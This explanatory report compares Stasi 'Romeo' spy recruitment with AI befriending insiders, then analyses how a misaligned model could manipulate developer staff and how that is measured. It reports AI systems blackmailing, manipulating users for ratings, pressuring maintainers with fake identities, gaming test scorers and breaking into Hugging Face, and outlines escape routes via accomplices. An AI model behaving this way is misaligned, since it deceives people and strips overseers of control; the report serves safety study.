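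It is less clear how often the method worked. The CIA says many women ended the relationship when their Romeo asked them to spy, but gives no count. It also says West Germany prosecuted 40 women for espionage during the Cold War, but these are not the same 40 women Wolf's agents had placed in government. After its early successes, the programme also went a long time without any. East German officials destroyed most of the records in 1990, so nobody can work out what share of the women who fell in love went on to spy.

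Romeos also accounted for only a small part of East German espionage. In *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, Herbstritt (2017) estimates that about 12,000 West Germans worked for the Stasi over 40 years. He studied the trials of roughly 500 of them and found that most had started out of some kind of conviction. About 15% had done so purely for material gain, and the Stasi had truly coerced only four.

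The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs gave similar figures in a talk summarised in Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland, einig Spitzel-Land?* (2011). He said ideology motivated 60% of western agents and personal affection, including old friendships as well as love affairs, motivated 7%. In *Women Agents in the East German State Security*, Müller-Enbergs and Friis (2021) complain that both journalists and scholars overemphasise seduction in writing about female agents. Still, affection seems to have been unusually effective at getting into the chancellor's office, one of Wolf's most valued targets, where staff were closely guarded.

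### What AI would change at each stage

Burkett describes recruitment as a cycle in which an officer finds someone with access, assesses them, develops a relationship, asks them to spy, and then manages them until the relationship ends or another officer takes over. AI would help much more with some of these steps than with others.

The Stasi often watched a woman for months before a Romeo agent approached her. A recruiter looking for targets today can use a language model to read public profiles and posts in any language, far faster than a team of analysts could. But employers don't usually publish who can reach their most sensitive systems, so the recruiter may still need a source inside the organisation. Reading public pages leaves few traces that the target's employer could see, though a company that provides the model might notice the requests.

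**Assessing.** On a day trip with Breitbach and Knaupmeier, Weissbach learned about Breitbach's taste in clothes and her love of dancing. Many people now volunteer far more personal things to an AI. An attacker who controlled someone's assistant, or stole its logs, would already have much of the information a recruiter wants. Other attackers would have to guess from what people write in public, where a bitter complaint about an employer may only reflect a bad week.

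**Befriending.** AI would probably save the most effort at this stage. The East German service rejected 99% of the men it considered as Romeos, by the CIA's account, and each successful candidate could spend years on one or two women. An AI can talk to thousands of people at once. Three Romeos failed to win over an interpreter at NATO's command centre in Paris before a fourth succeeded, whereas an AI could make a fortieth attempt under yet another name with very little effort.

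But an AI has no body, and much of what Romeos and other recruiters did required one. Söhler took Breitbach flying over Bonn on one of their first dates. When a former nun refused to sleep with her Romeo before marriage, the Stasi staged a wedding in Copenhagen, with agents playing the priest and the groom's mother. Anyone using an AI to recruit insiders would still have to pay people to do things like this.

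Some insiders will betray secrets to people they know only online. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, began by ordering videos by email from a jihadist website in London. A court later convicted him of disclosing classified information to the website's publishers. He already sympathised with their cause, though, and had approached them first.

A false friend also needs an identity that holds up under investigation. Knaupmeier reported her boyfriend, Weissbach, to her superiors, who investigated him and found nothing suspicious, partly because he had taken his stepfather's surname. A persona that exists only online has no home address or former colleagues, which would look suspicious to an investigator, but employees may not think to report an online friend. An openly artificial companion avoids this problem because nobody expects software to have a personal history. Its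 operator would instead have to get the right person to choose that product over others.

Friendships with an AI also leave much better records than love affairs do. Weissbach and Knaupmeier's conversations are lost, but a year of messages with a chatbot could survive on the target's phone, on a messaging platform and on the servers of whoever runs the model.

**Asking.** Asking the insider to help takes only one or a few conversations, so AI saves little labour. Romance-scam syndicates leave the equivalent stage to their most skilled people. AI mainly reduces the recruiter's own risk. Romeo spies almost always asked in a neutral country, so that they could get away if the woman refused. An operator working through an AI can stay at home throughout.

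The insider's risk is as high as ever, so he needs a reason to believe that the recruiter can protect him. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety and that it could protect him only if it knew who might expose him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. Cherkashin's sympathy evidently helped, but so did the fact that he clearly represented the KGB.

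A stranger online is harder to believe and may be an undercover police officer. At least ten of the Americans in the most recent group Herbig studied handed over information in hotel or motel rooms, where the FBI had become good at recording its stings.

Recruiters can also lie about whom they represent. Söhler claimed to work for the Soviet army, Kuo told Bergersen that the documents were for Taiwan, and the Romeo who succeeded in Paris pretended to be a Danish intelligence officer. Such lies are useful because many spies act from ideology, and a recruiter whose real cause doesn't appeal to an insider can pretend to serve one that does. AI could make these lies easier, because it can write like a native speaker of almost any language or a fellow believer in almost any cause.

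**Keeping agents.** New agents often have second thoughts. Klaus Rösler, a colonel in Wolf's service, wrote in 1972 that a recruiter often had to repeat the recruitment in part or in full. Herbstritt found that agents' political convictions usually weakened as they became disillusioned or tired of living a double life. Handlers responded with friendly conversation and regular payments. They preferred to have agents sign for the money, which made it harder to quit. Between 80% and 90% of western agents eventually received more than their expenses, although few had started for the money.

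An AI would be good at friendly conversation. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, became very upset when his handlers failed to reply. "I hate silence," he wrote in a letter he left for them in March 2000. An AI could answer such a message within seconds at any time of night. Hanssen's letters suggest that a strong bond with a handler can continue in writing, without regular meetings.

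AI might also solve the problem of replacing handlers. Women who spied for East Germany out of love usually stopped when the affair ended and rejected any replacement they were sent. An AI persona could keep the same name, manner and memories for decades while the people running it changed. But an update to a commercial model could break the bond, as it did for some Replika and ChatGPT users, so an attacker would have good reason to use a model whose weights it controlled.

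Someone still has to move the money and, if things go wrong, help the insider escape. AI also does little to hide what the insider does at work. Surveillance and tips made up nearly three-fifths of the known ways the authorities detected Herbig's latest group, and an AI that befriends an insider can't stop a colleague from noticing that he is copying files he doesn't need.

### What would count as evidence of use

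People who work on intelligence policy are already planning for AI recruiters. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, covers persuasive dialogue, digital personas and the use of AI in the recruitment cycle. Such plans show interest in the idea, but they don't show that anyone has recruited an insider this way.

Court records will be slow to show any recruitment by AI. Herbig's cases end in 2015, before modern chatbots existed, and those in the Swedish study end in 2024. Several of the spies in these histories spied for a decade or more before anyone caught them. If an AI began befriending an official in 2025, the public might not learn of it until the 2030s.

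Evidence of AI-written phishing doesn't fill this gap. A phishing message tricks someone into clicking a link or typing a password into a fake page, and the sender needs the victim's trust for perhaps a minute. A recruited insider usually knows he is handing over something he shouldn't, even if he is wrong about who receives it, and the recruiter often wants him to do it again. Good evidence of AI recruitment would include a long conversation with someone chosen for their access, signs that an AI wrote much of it, and a request to misuse that access. Without such a request, recruitment would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary online friendship or market research. Romance scammers who use AI come closest to this kind of recruitment, but they choose people for their money rather than their access.

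States also recruit strangers online without much befriending. The Swedish Security Service (2025) reports that countries such as Russia and Iran get people, often young, to carry out acts of violence in Europe. Some are "disposable agents" who receive instructions through social platforms and carry out a single mission. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Swedish study of convicted spies also found quick, opportunistic recruitment alongside long-term infiltration. A disposable agent doesn't need privileged access or much loyalty. AI could make this kind of recruitment cheaper too, but relationship-forming skill would contribute little.

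### Was befriending ever the hard part?

The American figures give good reason to doubt that a shortage of charming recruiters has held espionage back. Of the 67 people who started spying in 1990 or later, 59% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Friends or relatives recruited about 11 of the other 27 or so, and foreign intelligence services recruited about 16, roughly a quarter of the total. Nobody had to befriend Ames before he walked into the embassy. If most insiders already have a motive, a hostile service may gain more by being easy to contact than by spending a year charming someone who is content.

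These figures cover only people the authorities identified, and volunteers may be easier to catch. The FBI is widely reported to watch the entrances of the embassies volunteers walk into, whereas a patient recruiting officer can arrange safer ways to meet. Recruits may therefore make up a larger share of all spies than of known spies, though nobody knows how much larger.

A better reply to the doubt is that skilled befriending may have produced few spies because it was too expensive to do often. Suppose a service has ten officers who each cultivate four people a year, and one in 20 of those people agrees to spy, giving the service two new agents a year. An AI system that cultivated 10,000 people a year would match that with a success rate of one in 5,000, which is 250 times lower than the officers' rate.

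A mass approach works best when many people have something worth stealing. Suppose only 300 people in the world can reach what the attacker wants, and each person asked to betray their employer has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 33% if the attacker asks 40 of them and 95% if the attacker asks all 300. A mass approach to a small, alert organisation would therefore probably be discovered.

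But an attacker could have an AI befriend all 300, wait a year, and approach only the two or three who had become most attached to it or most resentful of their employer. The others would have little to report, because the AI would never have asked them for anything. Used this way, AI would do more to find people who were already close to volunteering than to turn loyal employees into traitors. The high share of volunteers in the American figures would then be a reason for concern, because it suggests that such people exist and that some may only be waiting for a safe way to begin.

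The groups with the most to gain from AI recruiters may be those that have never had trained human ones. A large state already has them, along with money, false passports and somewhere for an exposed agent to flee. A criminal gang or a political faction usually lacks most of these, and AI would replace only the recruiters. That might be enough to win over an insider who thinks he is doing a friend a small favour. But an insider who knows he may have to flee the country would want help escaping, which the group may be unable to provide.

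## How a misaligned model could gain from loyal staff

A misaligned model working inside the company that built it would already be in contact with staff whose loyalty could help it, whereas a gang or spy service that uses AI to befriend insiders first has to arrange that contact. Developers will probably use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and the staff who can widen such a model's permissions, approve its work or switch it off may talk to it all day.

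In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues argued that a misaligned model inside its developer would probably try to manipulate employees, and would probably succeed if the company had no specific defences against this. They argued that success could let the model escape the company's control, with possibly catastrophic results. They added that because the outcome could be so bad, even modest probabilities of an attempt and of its success would justify serious attention.

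The first premise relies on an old idea in AI safety, that a system with almost any lasting goal has a reason to stop people from altering it or shutting it down. Either would keep it from pursuing that goal. Such a system might try to copy its weights to an outside server by attacking the company's software or getting an employee to help. Dassanayake and colleagues accept that the models of 2025 probably couldn't run a sustained campaign of manipulation, and their argument is about later models.

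### Incentives, persuasion and deception

Dassanayake and colleagues split each of their three types of method in two. Incentives can be bribes or threats, persuasion can offer reasons or exploit biases, and deception can involve false claims or leave out something important.

A relationship with an employee would help a model use incentives, partly because the model has little to offer up front. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a few very ambitious employees might compromise security for the promise of an extreme personal reward. An intelligence service can pay cash up front, but a model that is still under its developer's control can usually only promise to pay later. No court would enforce that promise, so the employee would have to trust the model to keep it after it no longer needed her. A bribe from a model may therefore depend on trust more than an ordinary bribe does.

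Relationships are most obviously useful for persuasion. Dassanayake and colleagues list 38 techniques from simple to complex, with "building basic rapport" near the start and "creating dependency relationships" much later. To build rapport, the model makes small talk about shared interests. To create dependency, it becomes a source of support that the employee feels she can't do without. Other techniques on the list, such as exchanging favours that start small and gradually get larger, also need repeated contact.

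Trust also makes it easier for a model to deceive by omission. An engineer who has found a model's summaries accurate for months will probably stop reading the documents behind them. If a summary then leaves out a worrying result, she may never learn about it.

One of their scenarios combines all this without any bribe or threat. A model that works on safety research earns credibility with useful contributions, then asks for wider access to make faster progress. When researchers hesitate, it points to its record and to the harm that delay could cause. Eventually the researchers, who believe throughout that they are making AI safer, let it work directly on its own weights, supposedly to look for vulnerabilities.

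### Accomplices, unwitting helpers and advocates

Employees could help a misaligned model for very different reasons. An accomplice knowingly breaks the rules for it. She might share the model's aims, or she might care only about the model itself and never ask what it would do with its freedom. She is valuable because she can plan, lie to colleagues and try again if something goes wrong. She is also hard to recruit, because the model has to reveal what it wants, and one person who refuses and reports it could get it shut down. Human handlers can offer a spy protection or somewhere to flee, but this is difficult for a model that is itself asking for rescue.

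An unwitting helper thinks she is just doing her job. For example, the model might tell the engineer that a file transfer is a routine backup, and she might approve it. She needs to believe that the model is competent, but she doesn't need to love it. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, apparent competence increased persuasion more than warmth did, so an unwitting helper may be the most realistic of the three. She has no secret to keep, so nothing in her behaviour would worry her colleagues. But she helps only while each request looks normal, and she would probably raise the alarm if she found out what she had done.

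A sincere advocate believes that the model deserves better treatment, perhaps including freedom from its restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could encourage this belief by persuading employees that its welfare matters morally and requires freedom that current safety measures do not allow. The employees would be acting in good faith, and Dassanayake and colleagues take no position on whether their beliefs would be true.

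AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and nobody knows how to establish whether they do. Someone can come to take the possibility seriously by reading philosophy, without confiding in a chatbot, so an employee's concern for AI welfare is not evidence that a model has manipulated her. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot moved people slightly towards believing that AI is conscious, but this doesn't show that the belief is wrong. Many people rightly start to care about animal welfare after living with a dog.

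Whether a model has interests is also a separate question from whether it is safe to release. A model could be able to suffer and still have goals that would get people killed. An employee certain that it could suffer might reasonably ask the company to change how it trains the model, or to store its weights instead of deleting them, while agreeing that it should stay on the company's servers. A misaligned model would benefit if she instead treated its suffering as a reason to release it.

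An advocate's actions matter more for security than her beliefs. Colleagues can answer her if she argues her case at a meeting, and they may find that she is right. But if she secretly copies the weights, she has become an accomplice, even if her motives are good. A company that treated every concern about AI welfare as a symptom of manipulation would give its most worried employees a reason to stop raising their concerns openly, which could make them more likely to act in secret.

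### Would a model try?

The best-known evidence for the first premise is an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The model tried blackmail in 84% of the simulated runs.

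The 84% therefore measures how often the model chose blackmail in a situation built to bring the behaviour out. This is fairly good evidence that a model can be willing to coerce people, but we can't estimate from it how often a model would blackmail staff in ordinary work, where there is rarely such a convenient secret and there are usually other things to try. The engineer didn't exist, so the experiment also couldn't show whether the threat would have worked. It provides almost no evidence about relationships, because the model found the secret in the emails and didn't have to win anyone's trust.

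Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's finding that its model Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, most often in scenarios such as those about resisting shutdown. A test could then overstate the danger if the model is playing along with an obviously invented scenario, or understate it if the model is behaving better than it would outside a test.

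Dassanayake and colleagues also cite a less famous but more relevant experiment. In 2025 Marcus Williams and others found that models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings, while behaving normally with everyone else. The models didn't need a plan to escape, or any other plan, because training rewarded approval and some users were easier to get it from. A model trained partly on the ratings of its developer's own employees might pick up a similar habit.

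There is now at least one case of attempted coercion outside a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, which proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The maintainer was a stranger to the agent, not a colleague, and the stakes were tiny, but the agent still targeted a person whose approval it needed to reach its goal.

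Risk reports give a rough idea of how much developers prioritise this threat. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 has separate headings for eight pathways from a misaligned model to serious harm, including sabotaging safety research, copying out its own weights and sabotaging decisions within major governments. Anthropic's later report on Mythos Preview has six. None of the headings mentions manipulation of Anthropic's staff, but both reports also have a section on other pathways, and an employee's help could contribute to several of the named ones. For example, a model could copy out its weights with or without a human friend's help. Dassanayake and colleagues would prefer companies to separately address the case where a friend helps, because defences against software attacks might do nothing to stop it.

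### Would it work on the staff of an AI company?

Dassanayake and colleagues support their second premise mainly with studies of opinions and small requests. GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64% of structured debates. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. Other studies tested whether models could build rapport with volunteers, or trick them into clicking a suspicious link or running some code. None of these studies involved an employee breaking a serious rule. Dassanayake and colleagues write that nobody had yet tested whether a model could use manipulation to pursue a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight or obtaining its weights.

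The paper gives some reasons to think AI companies are especially vulnerable. Their staff work under intense competitive pressure, which a model could use as an argument for skipping a step. The work is so technical that the model may understand it better than the person who checks it. Giving advice is part of the model's job, so its attempts to persuade staff can look just like ordinary help.

Employees of these companies may also resist more than usual, because distrusting the model is part of some employees' jobs and many others have read about the blackmail experiment.

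A misaligned model may have little time to build loyalty. Some East German handlers ran an agent for a decade or more, but a model may have only months before its developer replaces it. The replacement could inherit its name, its manner and its memory of what an engineer had confided, but not necessarily its goal. A misaligned model that expected this would have to ask for help early, before it had built much of a relationship.

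A misaligned model might inherit the loyalty of staff without having to build it. People come to trust a good assistant because it is useful, even if it isn't scheming to win their trust. If a later version had a harmful goal, it would start with the trust that earlier versions had earned through honest work. A company therefore can't conclude that it is safe just because it finds no sign of a model deliberately cultivating anyone.

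### Would it lead to a loss of control?

The third premise has two versions. In the first, an employee helps the model copy its weights to an outside server, and the model then spreads, gathers resources and eventually pursues something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One disloyal employee could start this process but would rarely be enough to complete it, because the copy needs expensive hardware, someone has to keep paying for it, and the developer may notice and respond.

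In the second version, the model makes thorough testing seem overcautious and competitors seem closer than they are over many conversations, until the company relaxes its safeguards without anyone committing a dramatic betrayal. Dassanayake and colleagues think this kind of change is much harder to undo than a technical flaw, which engineers can patch. It would also be hard to recognise, because impatient managers and real competitors can push a company in the same direction without any help from a model. An investigator who found that a safety team had become less careful would struggle to tell how much of the change came from the team's AI assistant.

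### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research. The report is useful here mainly because it shows how far the agents got without anyone's help.

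The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The makers of the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could exchange messages with other agents, from which they were supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 of them did so, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. (They wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.)

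METR describes no human accomplice. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, then used technical flaws to get further in. A few agents requested and received access to restricted datasets, but METR doesn't say whether a person approved the requests. One agent made a request from a stolen account that looked well established, to improve its chances of approval.

The closest the agents came to recruiting a person was a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset and politely ask for access. An agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials came up with the plan and first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed it as social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick people rather than computers, and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from the same agent that had found the exposed credentials and later discovered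 the flaw that opened up Hugging Face's servers, so its objection to social engineering did not extend to hacking.

The incident counts against the idea that people are usually the weakest link, which Dassanayake and colleagues take from cybersecurity research. At least for these agents, the software was weak enough to exploit. If a model can achieve its goals by technical means, it has little reason to spend months building a friendship and risk exposure.

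But the incident is weak evidence about what a model would do if it worked alongside people every day. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, so their hacking isn't surprising. They also had nobody to befriend. None of the agents warned humans about the breach, and one of the few that considered it noted that there was "No user" to tell. METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

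Something like loyalty among the agents did matter in the incident. Some agents looked for others that were about to run out of budget and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances. One reluctant agent received a message urging it to honour its commitment because the result would "save hundreds". METR had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it listed helping peers or the group among the reasons for 21 of them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

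A model that runs as hundreds of copies can get help from those copies, which share its skills and need little persuasion. It would therefore want human help mostly for tasks that no copy could do.

### Short-term goals and approvals

Whether the agents counted as misaligned depends on the definition of misalignment. Before METR published its findings, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked and hadn't gone rogue. METR later found that many agents had recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on anyway, though their goal still seems to have been a passing score. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which compares this incident with others from the same summer, concludes that all the agents seemed focused on finishing the task, or appearing to finish it, rather than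 on any broader goal.

An agent like this, which cares only about this week's test, has little use for a loyal friend because it won't be around when the relationship becomes useful. The threat that Dassanayake and colleagues describe requires a model whose goals last for months, or one that works to benefit its successors. There was a hint of the second in July, when the agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left.

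Even an agent with a short-term goal may turn to people when it needs something only a person can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in late July, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project when it was supposed to be solving a security challenge. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers into agreeing. The Record noted that the agent's main strategy was social, unlike those of the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents disclosed shortly before.

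The maintainer refused, so the AI failed one of the few real tests of whether an AI can pressure someone into a harmful approval. However, the false identities had appeared only within the past few days, and open-source maintainers have good reason to be suspicious of code from strangers. An engineer reviewing the work of an assistant that has been right for a year has less reason to be suspicious. AISI also warns that in several cases the AI came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped it rather than any technical barrier.

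The behaviour was uncommon even under permissive conditions. AISI had allowed internet access, turned off the misuse filters and not told the agent to avoid social engineering. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI also couldn't be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### What a model can't hack, buy or hire

A model with strong technical skills could steal passwords and files. With money, it could rent computers or pay strangers to run errands. Money may be harder for a model to get than passwords. IST describes a Claude agent that needed a phone number to open an online account during a security exercise. It tried and failed to get money for one, then found a free way to register. That is only one case, and a model that could steal passwords might eventually steal money too.

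A misaligned model would gain less from loyal employees if hacking gets easier, but more if companies use AI to fix the flaws in their software, because employees would again be the easier route. According to IST, Hugging Face detected the July intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, so both trends may be under way.

A lack of loyal staff is most likely to limit a misaligned model when it needs help from one particular person. The simplest example is a physical task that software can't do, such as carrying a drive out of a building or reconnecting a cable that someone has pulled out. A hired stranger would have no pass to the data centre. An employee with a pass could take a bribe, and money has motivated more known spies than affection has. But she would have to believe that the model could pay, and if she did it only for the money, she might sell the story afterwards. It is unclear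 how often a model would need this kind of help, and one that already controlled the company's network might manage without it.

Approvals come up far more often. Both MJ Rathbun and the agent in AISI's test could write code and submit it, but a person rejected it. If an approval is only a record in a database, a model that is good at hacking might not need the approver at all. A company can make this obstacle stronger by requiring the approver to understand the change and defend it to a colleague, because the model then needs her to believe in the change. The more a company relies on human judgement as its last safeguard, the more a misaligned model would gain from being on good terms with the people who exercise it.

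Decisions about shutting a model down usually involve several people and a lot of argument. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had made up about 95% of the attackers, and barred its researchers from using it. The agents' technical success did not prevent this, and presumably caused it. A few respected employees arguing to keep the model in use might have helped it more than any stolen password.

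A misaligned model could benefit from loyal staff without any of them breaking a rule. It would be enough for someone to ask for another week of tests before a decision about the model, or to describe an incident as a problem with the test rather than the model. Both are often the right thing to do, so nobody could tell from the action alone whether fondness for the model had played a part. Mild goodwill among many of the people involved would help the model more than one devoted accomplice would, and a helpful and pleasant assistant tends to produce this anyway. If the goodwill were strong enough, the people able to switch the model off would keep choosing not to, so it wouldn't have to escape.

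Loyal staff could also defend a model in public. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o seem to have delayed its withdrawal without any special access. Journalists and regulators would take employees more seriously than users, because employees know the system from the inside. Employees who spoke up would break no law, and they might be right. A company can reasonably require two people to approve a transfer of weights and punish anyone who gets around the rule, but it can't reasonably forbid its staff to think well of a model or to say so. It therefore has few defences against the kind of loyalty that carries the least risk for an employee.

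## How the skill can be measured

Before releasing a model, a developer would want to know whether it could win this kind of loyalty, and what people would then do for it. Possible tests range from exam-style questions, which involve no people and take a few hours, to trials in which volunteers talk to a model for weeks. The quick tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but they are much less like the real situation, in which a person becomes loyal to a model and acts on that loyalty.

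### Component skills

A model might be unable to manipulate people because it lacks a skill that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing three such skills. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and predict what they will do as a result. Strategic planning includes changing a plan when something goes wrong. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which inside an AI company would include who has which permissions and where the company stores the model's weights. Public benchmarks exist for all three, but a company would have to write its own questions about its staff and systems and keep them secret.

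Google DeepMind already runs tests of this kind to assess misalignment. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth.

A poor score is reassuring only if the skill is necessary. Dassanayake and colleagues accept that their list may leave out some route to success, and that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The doubt is greater for attachment. ELIZA had no theory of mind, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private. A good score doesn't show much either, since a model that predicts feelings perfectly in a quiz could be dull to talk to.

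The results also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that leading models struggled with long-term planning. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated a real break-in at Hugging Face. A developer would now find it much harder to argue that its model is safe because it can't plan.

### Simulated users and scripted requests

Evaluators can also have a language model play the user. *CogManip* (2026) does this in 1,000 multi-turn scenarios and uses an AI judge to check for 15 manipulation strategies. Nobody gets hurt, so evaluators can test models and instructions that would be unethical to test on people.

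Tests with simulated users can give different results from tests with real ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers had a model argue for one side of a policy question. When they explicitly told it to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. When they gave it the same goal without telling it to manipulate, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the gap probably arose because simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation.

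Those figures cover only what the model did. A simulated user is even less useful for finding out whether a tactic works, because its affection is just text from a language model. Simulating a whole year of friendship wouldn't solve this problem. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that most simulators cover only a few sessions and produce unrealistic scenarios over longer periods. Simulators also can't reveal a risk that is absent from the data the simulating model learned from.

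Having real people rate invented conversations doesn't solve it either. American participants who rated the synthetic companion chats in *CompanionSim* liked and trusted the chatbot less when it made claims about its relationship with the user. Such a remark may seem creepy to an outsider but touching to someone who has talked to the chatbot every day for a year.

Some tests measure only whether a model is willing to try to persuade people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models they tested almost never agreed, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. A model's willingness doesn't show how persuasive it is, and a model that refuses may be very persuasive once someone has removed its safeguards.

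A manipulator might also conduct the relationship himself and have an AI write his messages. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen wrote 110 requests to test whether an AI agent would help (*Agentic Relationship Harm*, 2026). Half come from would-be manipulators, including one who wants to keep someone emotionally hooked through repeated messages. The other half come from people who may be targets of manipulation, because a model that refused to discuss the subject would fail those who need help. The agent, which ran Meta's llama3.2 on a local computer, gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests. General safety instructions reduced this only to 60%.

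A filter built for the purpose reduced harmful help to zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter blocked replies that an AI judge had scored as harmful and the same judge then graded the results. A second judge model also found no harmful help after filtering. People found the grading difficult too, since much of the advice a manipulator wants looks like ordinary relationship advice. Three annotators labelled 60 replies, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance), was 0.90 on whether the agent had refused but only 0.49 on whether it had given harmful help.

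The benchmark is useful for judging how easily a scammer could get help from an ordinary assistant. It doesn't test whether the advice works, or whether anyone would become attached to the agent itself.

### Single conversations with people

Researchers need human participants to find out whether a model's attempts at influence work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in total, one study for each pairing of a country (the UK, the US or India) with a subject (public policy, investment or health supplements).

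Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then turned over cards with prewritten arguments, all favouring the same side. The others talked for at least five exchanges to the model, which had the hidden goal of winning them over to one side. With half of these participants, the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, and with the other half it had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

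Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, which they learned at the end was fictional. In the other studies, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also either stake a bonus on their investment choice or give up part of one for a trial of a supplement.

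The table compares the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the model as with the cards, and 1 means there was no difference. The first number in each cell is for the model with instructions to manipulate, and the second is for the model without them.

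| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Opinion switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effect on investment opinions was large. Among people who initially held the opposite view, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The effects on action were smaller. In the investment studies, 62% staked their bonus after talking to the model with these instructions, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The differences in donations and supplement trials could easily be due to chance.

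Even the investment result is hard to interpret as compliance. People had just chosen how to split money between two funds, and they staked the bonus on that choice, so some may simply have felt surer of their decision after talking it over.

The ratios also depend on how persuasive the cards were. In the health studies, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the model seems weak there. A developer could make its model look safer by writing more persuasive cards.

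The studies' most useful lesson for later tests is that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. In the policy studies, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it was not significantly better at changing what people believed or did. In the investment and health studies, explicit instructions did make the model more effective on some measures of belief. The type of cue may matter more than the number. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

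The counts of manipulative cues are uncertain. An AI judge made them, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts agreed only slightly with the judge (an alpha of 0.15) and not at all with ordinary people (−0.05).

The judge looked for eight cues, including guilt, fear, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. None of them involves affection, so a model that won people over by being kind and attentive could get a perfect score.

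Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more willing to act, even though their existing opinions strengthened less often. A company with offices in several countries therefore couldn't safely rely on testing its model in only one of them.

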